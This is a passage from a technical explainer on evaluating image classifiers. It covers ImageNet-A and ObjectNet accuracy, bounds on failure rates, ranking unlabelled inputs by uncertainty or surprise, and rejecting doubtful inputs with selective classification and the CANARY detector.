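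Training on far more data made a bigger difference. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports 10.2% for a large network trained on ImageNet and 61.0% for the best of several networks trained on billions of Instagram photographs. By 2025, the scores were close to the estimate for people. The network in *DINOv3* (2025), which learned its features from unlabelled images, scored 86.9% with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet on top of those features. The best model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), trained on 5.4 billion images with accompanying text and then on captioned videos, scored 92.6%. It needed no ImageNet labels, because it picks the class whose name best matches the picture.

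| Classifier | Training images | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 10.2% |
| DeiT-base | ImageNet | 28.2% |
| Best Instagram-trained ResNeXt | Instagram | 61.0% |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images, then ImageNet | 86.9% |
| Perception Encoder | Images with text, then videos | 92.6% |

*IronViT* (2026) compares models on ImageNet and four variants, including ImageNet-A. It still finds Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, a model of the same kind, the strongest on average when no ImageNet training is allowed.

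An accuracy of 92.6% leaves about 555 errors, and many of these may be wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 images have a wrong label. They looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes, the shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time according to the corrected labels. On ImageNet-A, the two models agreed on 3,541 images, and their answer differed from the recorded label for 14.80% of them. The difference between the two rates is 12.23 percentage points, and 12.23% of 3,541 is 433.

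The calculation assumes that the two models share mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary pictures. This is doubtful because ImageNet-A's images were chosen for fooling classifiers, so 433 may not be a true minimum. But if 433 is roughly right, even a perfect classifier would score only about 94%, and the best models have little left to gain on this test.

### The bias of a filtered test set

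A high score on ImageNet-A shows that a model has overcome many of ResNet-50's weaknesses. It says much less about the model's own.

Suppose two classifiers each label about 90% of a large image collection correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A tester keeps only the images that the first classifier gets wrong. On this set the first classifier scores 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. The set also leaves out about nine tenths of the second classifier's errors, because the first classifier got those images right.

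In reality, the errors of different networks overlap. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored only about 2% on ImageNet-A. The bias is therefore smaller than in the example, but a tester still can't use the set to compare a ResNet-50 with a newer network, or to estimate how often either fails in use. To find the errors of a new classifier, the tester has to repeat the filtering with that classifier. Judging by the dragonfly figures, this seems feasible wherever large collections of labelled photographs exist, though graduate students needed several months to choose the final images by hand.

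### ObjectNet

ObjectNet avoids this bias because its makers arranged the photographs instead of filtering them by a classifier's predictions. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, they recruited people online to take the pictures and controlled the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. A photograph might show a chair lying on its side or a household object in the wrong room. These controls weaken the cues that a classifier could otherwise use. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

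The best model in *Perception Encoder* gets 88.2% accuracy on the shared classes and 79.0% when it has to choose among all 313 classes. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 photographs in the shared classes (2.3%) have wrong labels, compared with 5.8% for ImageNet-A. Label errors therefore explain a smaller share of the remaining errors here than in ImageNet-A.

ObjectNet can also reveal large differences between networks that look small on an ordinary test set. *DINOv3* compares many networks, each with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. On the ImageNet validation set, Perception Encoder scores 89.3% and Franca, a network trained only on openly available data, scores 84.8%. The gap grows from 4.5 points to almost 26 on ObjectNet, where they score 80.2% and 54.5%, and to over 32 points on ImageNet-A.

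Researchers now also use both collections to test warning scores for classifiers in operation, for example in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026). Neither collection shows how often a classifier will fail in a particular application, because neither is a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive there.

### How many images without a failure

To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to go back to random sampling. Suppose a classifier fails on a share $p$ of all inputs. The probability that $n$ independent random inputs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

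$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If 300 images produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 images without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 images to make the same claim.

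The tester can count every error as a "failure", or only errors above a chosen confidence, as long as the definition is fixed beforehand. If only confident errors count, the result is a share of all inputs, including those the classifier was not confident about. To bound the share of confident answers that are wrong, the tester has to sample from the confident answers only.

The images have to be independent, and frames from one video aren't. At 30 frames per second, 30,000 frames last less than 17 minutes and may show only a few dozen different signs. Counting each physical sign once is safer for a sign classifier, but images from a single town may still share a sign design or a camera fault.

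The labels also have to be far more accurate than ImageNet's. If 1% of 30,000 labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about 300 times, and somebody has to check each case. Once engineers have corrected the classifier using the failures found in a sample, finding no failures on the same images no longer supports the bound, so the tester has to draw new ones.

Finally, the bound applies to the average over all inputs. If snow-covered signs make up 0.1% of inputs, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30, and no failures among 30 images shows only that the failure rate for such signs is below about 10%. To lower that bound to 1%, the tester needs 300 images of snow-covered signs without a failure. A random sample would have to contain about 300,000 images to include that many, so it is much easier to photograph snow-covered signs on purpose.

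## Choosing which unlabelled inputs to inspect first

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how often a classifier fails, but most of the labels go to inputs that the classifier gets right. If it is wrong on 2% of inputs, labelling 1,000 of them at random exposes about 20 errors. A tester who has a million unlabelled images but can label only 1,000 would like to start with those most likely to be misclassified. Software engineers call this test prioritisation. A program scores every image and sorts the images by score, and people label them from the top.

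Most of the scores measure either uncertainty or surprise. Uncertainty scores use the classifier's output probabilities, while surprise scores compare the network's internal activations on an image with its activations on the training data.

### Grading a ranking

To compare scores, researchers rank a labelled test set by each score and check how early the misclassified inputs appear. One measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified input ranks above a randomly chosen correctly classified one. A random order gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1.

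Software engineers prefer the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For $n$ inputs with $m$ errors at positions $r_1, \dots, r_m$,

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_m}{nm} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

With ten inputs and errors at positions 1 and 4, the APFD is 0.80. Putting both errors first would give only 0.90, because the second error can't also be in first place. If a share $f$ of the inputs are errors, the maximum is $1 - f/2$, and the two measures are related by

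$$\text{APFD} = \frac{f}{2} + (1-f) \times \text{AUROC}$$

An APFD of 0.7 is therefore poor for a classifier that is nearly always right but close to perfect for one that is wrong half the time.

### Distance-based surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, introduced the best-known surprise score for classifiers, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA). Write $\alpha(x)$ for the list of activations that an input $x$ produces in a chosen layer. DSA first finds $x_a$, the training example with the closest activations among those in the class that the network predicts for $x$. It then finds $x_b$, the example of any other class closest to $x_a$. The score is

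$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\|}$$

The denominator scales the distance, because a distance of 5 means more when the next class is 6 away than when it is 60 away. The formula does not require the true label of $x$.

Ouyang and colleagues proposed three modifications to make the score better at detecting corner cases:

- **Input-based:** $x_b$ is the example of another class closest to $x$ itself, and the denominator is the distance from $x$ to it.
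- **Class centres:** the centres of the two classes replace $x_a$ and $x_b$, and the score compares the distances from $x$ to each centre.
- **Local centres:** the centre of a small group of training examples around $x_a$, and of another around $x_b$, replaces the centre of each whole class.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the training set has one example of the predicted class at (0, 0) and one of another class at (10, 0). With one example per class, all three modifications give the same score.

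| Input's activations | Original DSA | Modified DSA |
|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 0) | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| (0, 20) | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The input at (4.5, 0) lies almost midway between the classes, and the one at (0, 20) is far from both. The original version gives the distant input a much higher score, because its score has no upper limit as an input moves away from the data. In the modified version, the two distances become nearly equal far from the data, so the score approaches 1 and the two inputs score almost the same. A modified score above 1 means the input is closer to another class than to the one the network predicted.

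Using centres matters when the training data contain outliers. Suppose the predicted class has nine examples at (0, 0) and one at (4.4, 0), perhaps a badly written digit. The input at (4.5, 0) is now 0.1 from an example of its class, and its score drops to about 0.02 in both the original and the input-based version. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) describe the same weakness in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, where an input that lies near noise in the training data looks unsurprising. Using class centres restores the score to 0.74, and using local centres of five examples gives 0.66.

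A class centre may fall where the class has few examples or none. For instance, if people write 7 both with and without a crossbar, the centre may lie between the two groups. Local centres avoid this if the groups are large enough. The printed formula for a centre averages the training images and then computes the activations of that average. Averaging the activations of the individual images seems more natural, so the released code is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

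No version helps with the input at (0.5, 0) if its true class is the other one. The network has placed it among training examples of the wrong class, so it will look typical under a score based on distance to those examples. The white dog from the previous section could easily end up there if the network represents it much like a white cat.

### What the modified scores detected

Ouyang and colleagues tested the four versions on a small network that classified 99.17% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They also tested the versions on MNIST digits altered by four attacks, and on photographs of metal castings that a second network sorted into sound and defective with 97.90% accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors. The figures for unaltered digits and castings come from each network's last layer.

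| Test images | Original | Input-based | Class centres | Local centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| MNIST, FGSM attack | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| MNIST, BIM attack | 0.951 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.992 |
| MNIST, PGD attack | 0.959 | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.992 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.839 | 0.893 | 0.851 | 0.967 |
| Castings | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.995 | 0.991 |

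The accuracies imply only about 83 errors among the 10,000 digits and 15 among the 715 castings. On the digits, the original version ranks about 240 correct images above a typical error and the local-centre version ranks about 34, a useful reduction in the number of images to label. On the castings, the difference between 0.995 and 0.991 is about three places in the ranking, which is too small to show which version is better.

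The casting result may also have a simpler explanation. Suppose the output layer gives the probabilities of the two classes, and training images of each class cluster near certainty. An input with confidence $p$ then lies at a distance proportional to $1-p$ from the centre of its predicted class and to $p$ from the centre of the other, so its class-centre score is about $(1-p)/p$. Sorting inputs from highest score to lowest therefore gives the same order as sorting them from lowest confidence to highest. On the layer before the output, the class-centre version scored only 0.78. The paper compares the versions of DSA with each other but not with confidence, so it is unclear whether the activations added any information beyond confidence.

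Ouyang and colleagues' definition of corner cases includes boundary cases, but in these measurements they counted only misclassified inputs, reasoning that not all corner cases are detectable. The experiments therefore treat every boundary case as normal data and penalise a score that ranks such images near the top. The attack experiments don't test detection of boundary cases either. In them, DSA often picks out images that an attacker has already altered, which is a different task from finding the unaltered images that are easiest to attack.

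Tests on altered images can also overstate how well a score works. Weiss and colleagues trained 100 networks on MNIST and measured how well the original DSA separated ordinary test digits from modified ones, whether or not the network classified them correctly. The mean AUROC was 0.97 for adversarial digits but 0.84 for digits with more realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast. They also cite a case in which the choice of layer changed the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82.

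DSA was slow at first because it compares each new input with the whole training set. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the software to run up to 33 times as fast. They also found that using only a random third of the training data reduced detection performance on adversarial digits by less than 1%.

### Ranking by uncertainty

DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only the output probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

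$$\text{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

The score is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. For points A and B from the three-point example, with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, it is 0.47. For point C, the confident error, it is 0.0001. A tester working down from the highest score would label A, which is classified correctly, but would probably run out of budget long before reaching C.

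With two classes, DeepGini ranks inputs in the same order as confidence does, but with more classes the order can differ. An image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 scores 0.48, and one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.56, although both have a confidence of 0.6. Another common score, the margin between the top two probabilities, ranks the first image ahead of the second because its top two probabilities are closer together.

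### Uncertainty against surprise

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) reports that uncertainty scores significantly outperformed surprise adequacy. The uncertainty scores had a correlation with misclassification of about 0.4 on real data and about 0.6 when the data also included adversarial examples.

Weiss and Tonella (2022) ran a much larger study in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, comparing DeepGini with 38 other methods and training 100 networks for each task. The table gives the APFD in percent, first for the ordinary test set and then for one that adds corrupted inputs. IMDB is a collection of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Neuron coverage ranks inputs by how many neurons they activate above a threshold.

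| Test set | DSA | DeepGini | Lowest confidence first | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.5 / 69.7 | 98.2 / 87.8 | 98.2 / 88.1 | 38.6 / 45.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.7 / 71.5 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 41.3 / 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 48.6 / 46.5 |
| IMDB | 66.2 / 65.2 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 26.5 / 30.8 |

DeepGini beat DSA on every test set, though only narrowly on Fashion-MNIST with corruptions. On MNIST it took about a second, while DSA took nearly 18 minutes. But Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini and plain confidence. The two rank inputs identically on IMDB, because it has only two classes. Neuron coverage scored below the 50% expected from a random order.

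The CIFAR-10 figures look low partly because the networks classified only about 69% of inputs correctly, so even a perfect ranking would have scored only about 85%.

Converting AUROC to APFD allows a rough comparison with the modified scores. On the MNIST network of Ouyang and colleagues, the local-centre version had an AUROC equivalent to an APFD of 99.2%, slightly above DeepGini's 98.2%. However, the original DSA reached 97.2% on that network and only 92.5% in the larger study. The choice of network and layer evidently changes the result by more than the one-point gap between the local-centre version and DeepGini, so only a test of both on the same network could show which is better. The later comparisons described below don't include the modified versions either.

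In those comparisons, DSA performed closer to the uncertainty scores. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, tested eight combinations of image dataset and network. DSA had an average APFD of 81.8%, and DeepGini 83.0%. On corrupted images the averages were 71.0% and 71.2%, and DSA scored higher in three of the eight cases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, used 14 combinations, including some with text, and a measure on which a perfect order scores 1. DSA averaged 0.878 and DeepGini 0.883. For the first 500 inputs in the ranking, which matter most to a tester with a small budget, the averages were 0.62 and 0.65.

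Some published figures for surprise are much worse because they come from ordering inputs by surprise coverage rather than by surprise itself. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise into bins and favours inputs that fill an empty bin. This gives a varied test set, from familiar inputs to strange ones, but doesn't put the most surprising inputs first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, used it with a version of DSA and report an APFD of about 50%, no better than chance. Weiss and Tonella saw the same effect on MNIST, where DSA scored about 65% when inputs were ordered by coverage and 92.5% when they were ordered by surprise.

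### The effect of the attack

Adversarial examples make a poor benchmark for these scores because the result depends on when the attack stops. Weiss and Tonella argue that these examples give DeepGini an unfair advantage. Many attacks make the smallest change that produces an error, so the wrong class gets only slightly more probability than the correct one, which makes the uncertainty easy to detect. In the original DeepGini study, which used adversarial examples, DeepGini's average percentage of faults detected (APFD) on MNIST was over 98%. On corrupted digits, it was more than ten points lower.

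By contrast, when Li and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary images with images altered by five attacks, DeepGini scored about 50% on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, roughly what a random order would score. This is probably because some of these attacks, including PGD, can keep raising the loss after the classifier's answer has changed, which turns an uncertain error into a confident one. Testers should therefore check which attacks produced the test images before trusting such scores.

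### Attempts to expose confident errors

Several recent methods try to correct the weakness that put point C last. FAST, the method of Chen and colleagues, assumes that confident errors often draw on features that contribute little when the network is confidently right. For each class, it switches off one feature at a time and measures how much the average confidence drops on correctly classified training images. It then removes the least useful features and recalculates the probabilities. Confident errors should lose more confidence than correct answers, which moves them up the ranking. FAST had an average APFD of 85.4%, compared with 83.0% for DeepGini, and took about two minutes to rank 10,000 images. But if a network recognises cats by their white fur, that feature also helps it get cats right, so FAST would probably keep it and still miss the white dog.

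Liu and colleagues' method selects 30 versions of the network saved during training and measures how much the probabilities for an input differ between each saved version and the final one. It adds this difference to a score that is higher when the final version's margin is smaller. An input on which the final network is confident can still rank high if earlier versions gave different probabilities. On the 14 combinations, the method averaged 0.909, compared with DeepGini's 0.883, and for the first 500 inputs it averaged 0.70. It requires the saved versions, which a tester who receives a finished classifier from a supplier may not have. It also can't detect an error that the network made in the same way throughout training.

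Li and colleagues rank inputs by a weighted average of an ambiguity score and an atypicality score, with default weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They estimate both scores from the density of training examples around an input's activations. The ambiguity score measures how strongly the nearest rival class competes with the predicted one, and the atypicality score measures how weakly the predicted class's own examples support the prediction. In the two-activation example, the input at (4.5, 0) would score high for ambiguity and the one at (0, 20) for atypicality.

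They tested the combined score on six datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. It had the best APFD in 14 of these 18 settings and the second best in the other four. The gains on ordinary images were modest, such as a rise from 77.2% with DeepGini to 78.8% on CIFAR-10. On adversarial images of house numbers, the APFD rose from 50.3% to 65.8%. Either score alone generally did worse than a mixture, which is good evidence that the two find partly different errors.

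However, the input at (0.5, 0) scores low on both measures because it is close to many examples of the predicted class and far from examples of other classes. Combining the measures therefore gives no more reason to inspect it than either gives alone.

### Deciding what not to label

A tester can also leave the lowest-ranked inputs unlabelled. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried this at Hyundai on a network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as vehicle or lane marking. To label these images, people have to colour in each region by hand, and at public prices one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600.

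The Mahalanobis distance replaced the search through training examples. It measures how far an input's activations are from the average for a class, allowing for how much the class varies in each direction. Computing it was about 220 times as fast as computing the earlier density-based surprise score. The images ranked most surprising showed complex shadows, several vehicles at once or strong headlights at night.

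When the least surprising half of the images were skipped, fewer than 5% of them had a serious error in the vehicles, lanes or road markings. An error counted as serious if the overlap between the network's region and the correct one was less than half of their combined area. With a stricter limit, more of the skipped images counted as wrong.

Halving the inspection effort may be worth a 5% error rate while a network is still in development. That error rate is harder to accept in a final safety test, because skipping an image amounts to assuming that the network classified it correctly. Misclassified images that look typical are therefore missed, and no later step in the test will find them.

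### Dividing the budget

The largest share of a labelling budget should go to inputs with the most uncertain predictions, because selecting by uncertainty finds the most errors per label in most of these comparisons and takes almost no computation. The model's plain confidence score is a good enough measure of uncertainty. Some of the budget should go to surprising inputs, and some to inputs chosen at random, since a confident error on a typical input will rank near the bottom for both uncertainty and surprise.

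Suppose a tester has 100,000 unlabelled images and can afford 1,000 labels. A reasonable first division is:

1. 300 images drawn at random from the whole collection, before any ranking.
2. The 500 images with the lowest confidence among the rest.
3. The 200 most surprising images among those with a confidence above 0.95.

The random images have to be drawn first, because a sample of what the rankings leave behind would no longer represent the collection. Restricting the surprise ranking to confident answers keeps it from selecting the same doubtful images as the uncertainty ranking. It also makes sense to compute surprise on a hidden layer, since a score from the output layer may largely repeat the confidence. How to divide the budget is a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues give atypicality a weight of 0.2, which suggests giving uncertainty the larger share, but their weight applies to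 scores, not to shares of a budget.

Kim and colleagues point out that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant to the task, such as a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs. Labellers therefore need to be able to answer "none of the classes", and the tester has to decide whether the classifier could receive such an image in use. Labelling many near-duplicates also wastes effort. If 50 of the 500 doubtful images are consecutive frames of one blurred sign, labelling two or three of them is enough.

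Suppose the tester finds 6 errors among the random images, 200 among the doubtful ones and 30 among the surprising ones. The estimated error rate is 2%, based only on the random images. Dividing all 236 errors by 1,000 labels would give 23.6%, which reflects how the tester chose the images more than how well the classifier performs. The random images also provide a baseline for judging the rankings on this collection. Errors made up 40% of the doubtful images and 15% of the surprising ones, so both rankings found errors far more often than random selection did. A ranking that found errors in only 2% of its images would be a waste of computation. Weiss and Tonella recommend comparing every method with random selection, after finding that neuron coverage performed worse.

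Now suppose two of the six random errors had high confidence and low surprise. At a rate of two in 300, the whole collection would contain about 670 such errors, although with so few cases the true number could be anywhere from about 80 to 2,400. Labelling further down either ranking would find them slowly. The tester will do better to look at what the two images show and collect more like them, as with the snow-covered signs, and to use more of the next batch of labels on random images.

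## Rejecting doubtful inputs during operation

The scores that rank unlabelled images for testing are also useful in a car, which has to act on the classifier's output at once and can't wait for people to label an image. In selective classification, the classifier rejects an image if its score is bad enough and leaves the decision to a driver, a slower model or a cautious default.

### Coverage and risk

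Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One is the ordinary classifier $f$. The other is a selection function $g$, which is 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it declines. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

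Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. A classifier that accepts 800 of 1,000 images and misclassifies 16 of those 800 has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%.

The selection function usually compares a score, such as confidence, with a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

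*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to trade risk against coverage. One can set a maximum acceptable risk and answer as many inputs as possible, or set a minimum acceptable coverage and minimize the risk. A clinic whose doctors can review only 100 scans a day would start by setting the coverage, because the classifier has to answer the rest.

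*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports a curve for a ResNet-18 that misclassified 708 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column, calculated from these counts, shows the number of correct answers lost per error removed at each further step.

| Coverage | Errors among the answers | Selective risk | Correct answers lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | – |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% | 1.4 |
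| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 4.4 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 17 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 56 |

Rejecting the least confident tenth of the images is worthwhile because it removes 60% of the errors. After that, removing each error means rejecting many more correct answers, because the remaining errors have confidence as high as that of thousands of correct answers. Eight errors remain even when the classifier rejects half of its inputs.

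The three-point example shows the same problem. A threshold of 0.9 rejects A, which is classified correctly, and B, which is misclassified, because both have a confidence of 0.62. It accepts C, which is misclassified with a confidence of 0.99995. The threshold therefore raises the selective risk from 67%, with two of three answers wrong, to 100%, with the only accepted answer wrong. Temperature scaling can't help, because with two classes it doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence.

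### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives a 2% error rate on one labelled sample may give a higher rate on another, so Geifman and El-Yaniv add a statistical margin when choosing it. Their algorithm sorts a labelled sample by confidence and runs a binary search for the lowest threshold that keeps an upper bound on the true selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs, within the target. It calculates this bound at each candidate threshold from the number of answers and errors. Because the search tries several thresholds, the algorithm divides the permitted probability that a bound fails among them.

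With a target error rate of 1%, the method classified 78.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while classifying almost 60% of images, counting a prediction as correct if the true class was among the top five.

The margin depends on how many labels are available. With a target error rate of 5% and 250 labelled images, Gogulapati could justify a threshold at which the classifier answered 70.8% of the test set. With 1,000 labelled images, the figure was 84.8%. The classifier answered 845 of those 1,000 images at that threshold and got 15 wrong, an error rate of 1.8%. The upper bound on the error rate was higher, at 4.0%, partly because it had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once.

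Like the bounds from random sampling, these guarantees concern only the average, so a sign classifier could meet its target and still misread most snow-covered signs. If snow becomes more common than in the labelled sample, the guarantees no longer apply.

### The blind spot of confidence

Shin and Kim explain geometrically what a confidence threshold misses. The last layer of a network turns a feature vector $\phi(x)$ into logits, $z = W\phi(x) + b$, and confidence is a single number computed from those logits. To a first approximation, a small change to the features affects confidence only if it has a component along the confidence gradient, the direction in which confidence rises fastest. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has 768 features, which leaves 767 independent directions in which small changes have little or no effect on confidence.

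The three-point classifier has two features and a score of $3x_1 + 4x_2$. Adding ten times (4, −3) to point C at (−2, −1) moves it to (38, −31), where the score is still −10 and the confidence is still 0.99995. The new point could be far from all the training data, and the confidence would not show this.

In a deep network, the result holds only locally because the gradient points in a different direction for each input. It also applies to any single smooth score, including one that uses all 768 features in a more sophisticated way. The argument therefore proves that confidence leaves out information, but not that this information would reveal errors. Shin and Kim treat that as an empirical question.

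### Measuring distance in the features

The obvious way to use the rest of the feature vector is to measure how far it lies from those of the training images. A Mahalanobis detector represents each class $c$ by its average feature vector $\mu_c$ and describes the spread around these averages with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

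The matrix rescales each direction by how much the features normally vary along it. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 10 in another. An input 3 units from the average in the first direction scores 9, while one 20 units away in the second scores 4.

A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training example instead of the averages. TrustScore compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, much as distance-based surprise adequacy does.

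Shin and Kim tested how well these scores rank correct answers above errors on altered and unusual images. The table gives the average AUROC for three networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |

None of the distances ranks inputs for rejection better than confidence does, and on ViT-B/16 two of them do worse than a random order. Researchers developed Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors mainly to recognise unfamiliar images rather than misclassified ones. A blurred photograph can be far from the training images and still get the right label.

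Combining distance with confidence doesn't always help either. Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression to confidence, entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and the distance to the centre of the predicted class. Among the 5,000 most trusted images, the number of errors rose from 8 to 34. Gogulapati suggests that confidence differs so little among these images that noise in the distance can easily reorder them. The experiment used one training run, and its distance measure ignored correlations between features, so a better measure might have done less harm.

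### How CANARY works

Shin and Kim attribute the weak results to distance being largely redundant with confidence. Training makes the classes differ along the directions that the last layer uses, so an ordinary distance mostly measures how well an input fits its class along those directions, which confidence already reflects. On ViT-B/16, comparing an input with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC of a distance by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

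Their detector, CANARY, therefore removes the main directions before measuring distance. It needs no retraining of the classifier:

1. Collect the feature vectors of the training images that the classifier gets right. Find the 512 directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis, and subtract the part of each vector that lies along them. On ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
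2. For a new image, compute the residual and measure its distance to the 100th nearest residual among the training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance to a percentile $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert confidence to a percentile $s_m$ in the same way, so that a high value of either means a typical correct answer.
4. Combine the two as $S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$ and reject images with a low $S$.

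The weight $w$ is chosen so that the combined score ranks ordinary validation images well. It was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the five main networks, so confidence always receives the larger weight.

Suppose a correct answer has percentiles of 0.5 for confidence and 0.6 for distance, and a confident error has 0.9 and 0.01. With $w = 0.8$, the correct answer scores −0.66 and the error −1.01, so CANARY would reject the error first. With $w = 0.95$, the scores are −0.68 and −0.33, so it would reject the correct answer first. On networks with the higher weight, even a residual in the most unusual 1% often does not outweigh high confidence.

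### What CANARY gains

The main test had 385 conditions, 77 for each of five networks. For each network, 75 conditions used ImageNet pictures with one of 15 kinds of corruption at one of five strengths. The other two used ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

Shin and Kim's main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, minus the smallest area any ranking could achieve with the same classifier. By this measure, CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 conditions. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The table gives the AUROC with confidence alone and then with CANARY.

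| Network | $w$ | All 77 conditions | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 → 0.8545 | 0.6842 → 0.6865 | 0.8272 → 0.8289 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 → 0.8401 | 0.5538 → 0.5562 | 0.8244 → 0.8306 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 → 0.8576 | 0.6982 → 0.7117 | 0.8373 → 0.8519 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 → 0.8377 | 0.6685 → 0.6798 | 0.8197 → 0.8388 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 → 0.8406 | 0.6240 → 0.6396 | 0.8133 → 0.8413 |

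The 382 conditions are good evidence that CANARY does no harm, though they are not fully independent, since 75 of every 77 use corrupted versions of the same pictures. The gains are small. The largest in the table is 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, which means that CANARY puts a randomly chosen error and a randomly chosen correct answer in the right order about three more times in every 100.

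Of these tests, ImageNet-A is the closest to a collection of confident errors. The ResNet-50's confidence is hardly better than chance at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones on this test, which is unsurprising for images chosen because ResNet-50s misclassified them. CANARY improves on this by only 0.002.

CANARY improves AUROC more when confidence alone is poor at separating errors from correct predictions. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. CANARY raised AUROC by 0.08 percentage points for the version whose confidence separated errors better, and by 0.42 points for the other. An engineer can therefore predict roughly whether CANARY is worth adding by measuring the AUROC of confidence on ordinary validation images. Its overhead is small, at about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card and 0.6 GB of stored residuals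 for ViT-B/16.

CANARY can't detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class, because such an input has an ordinary residual. Shin and Kim state this limit. For example, if a network represents a white dog just as it represents white cats, CANARY will accept the image of the dog.

### Two scores and two thresholds

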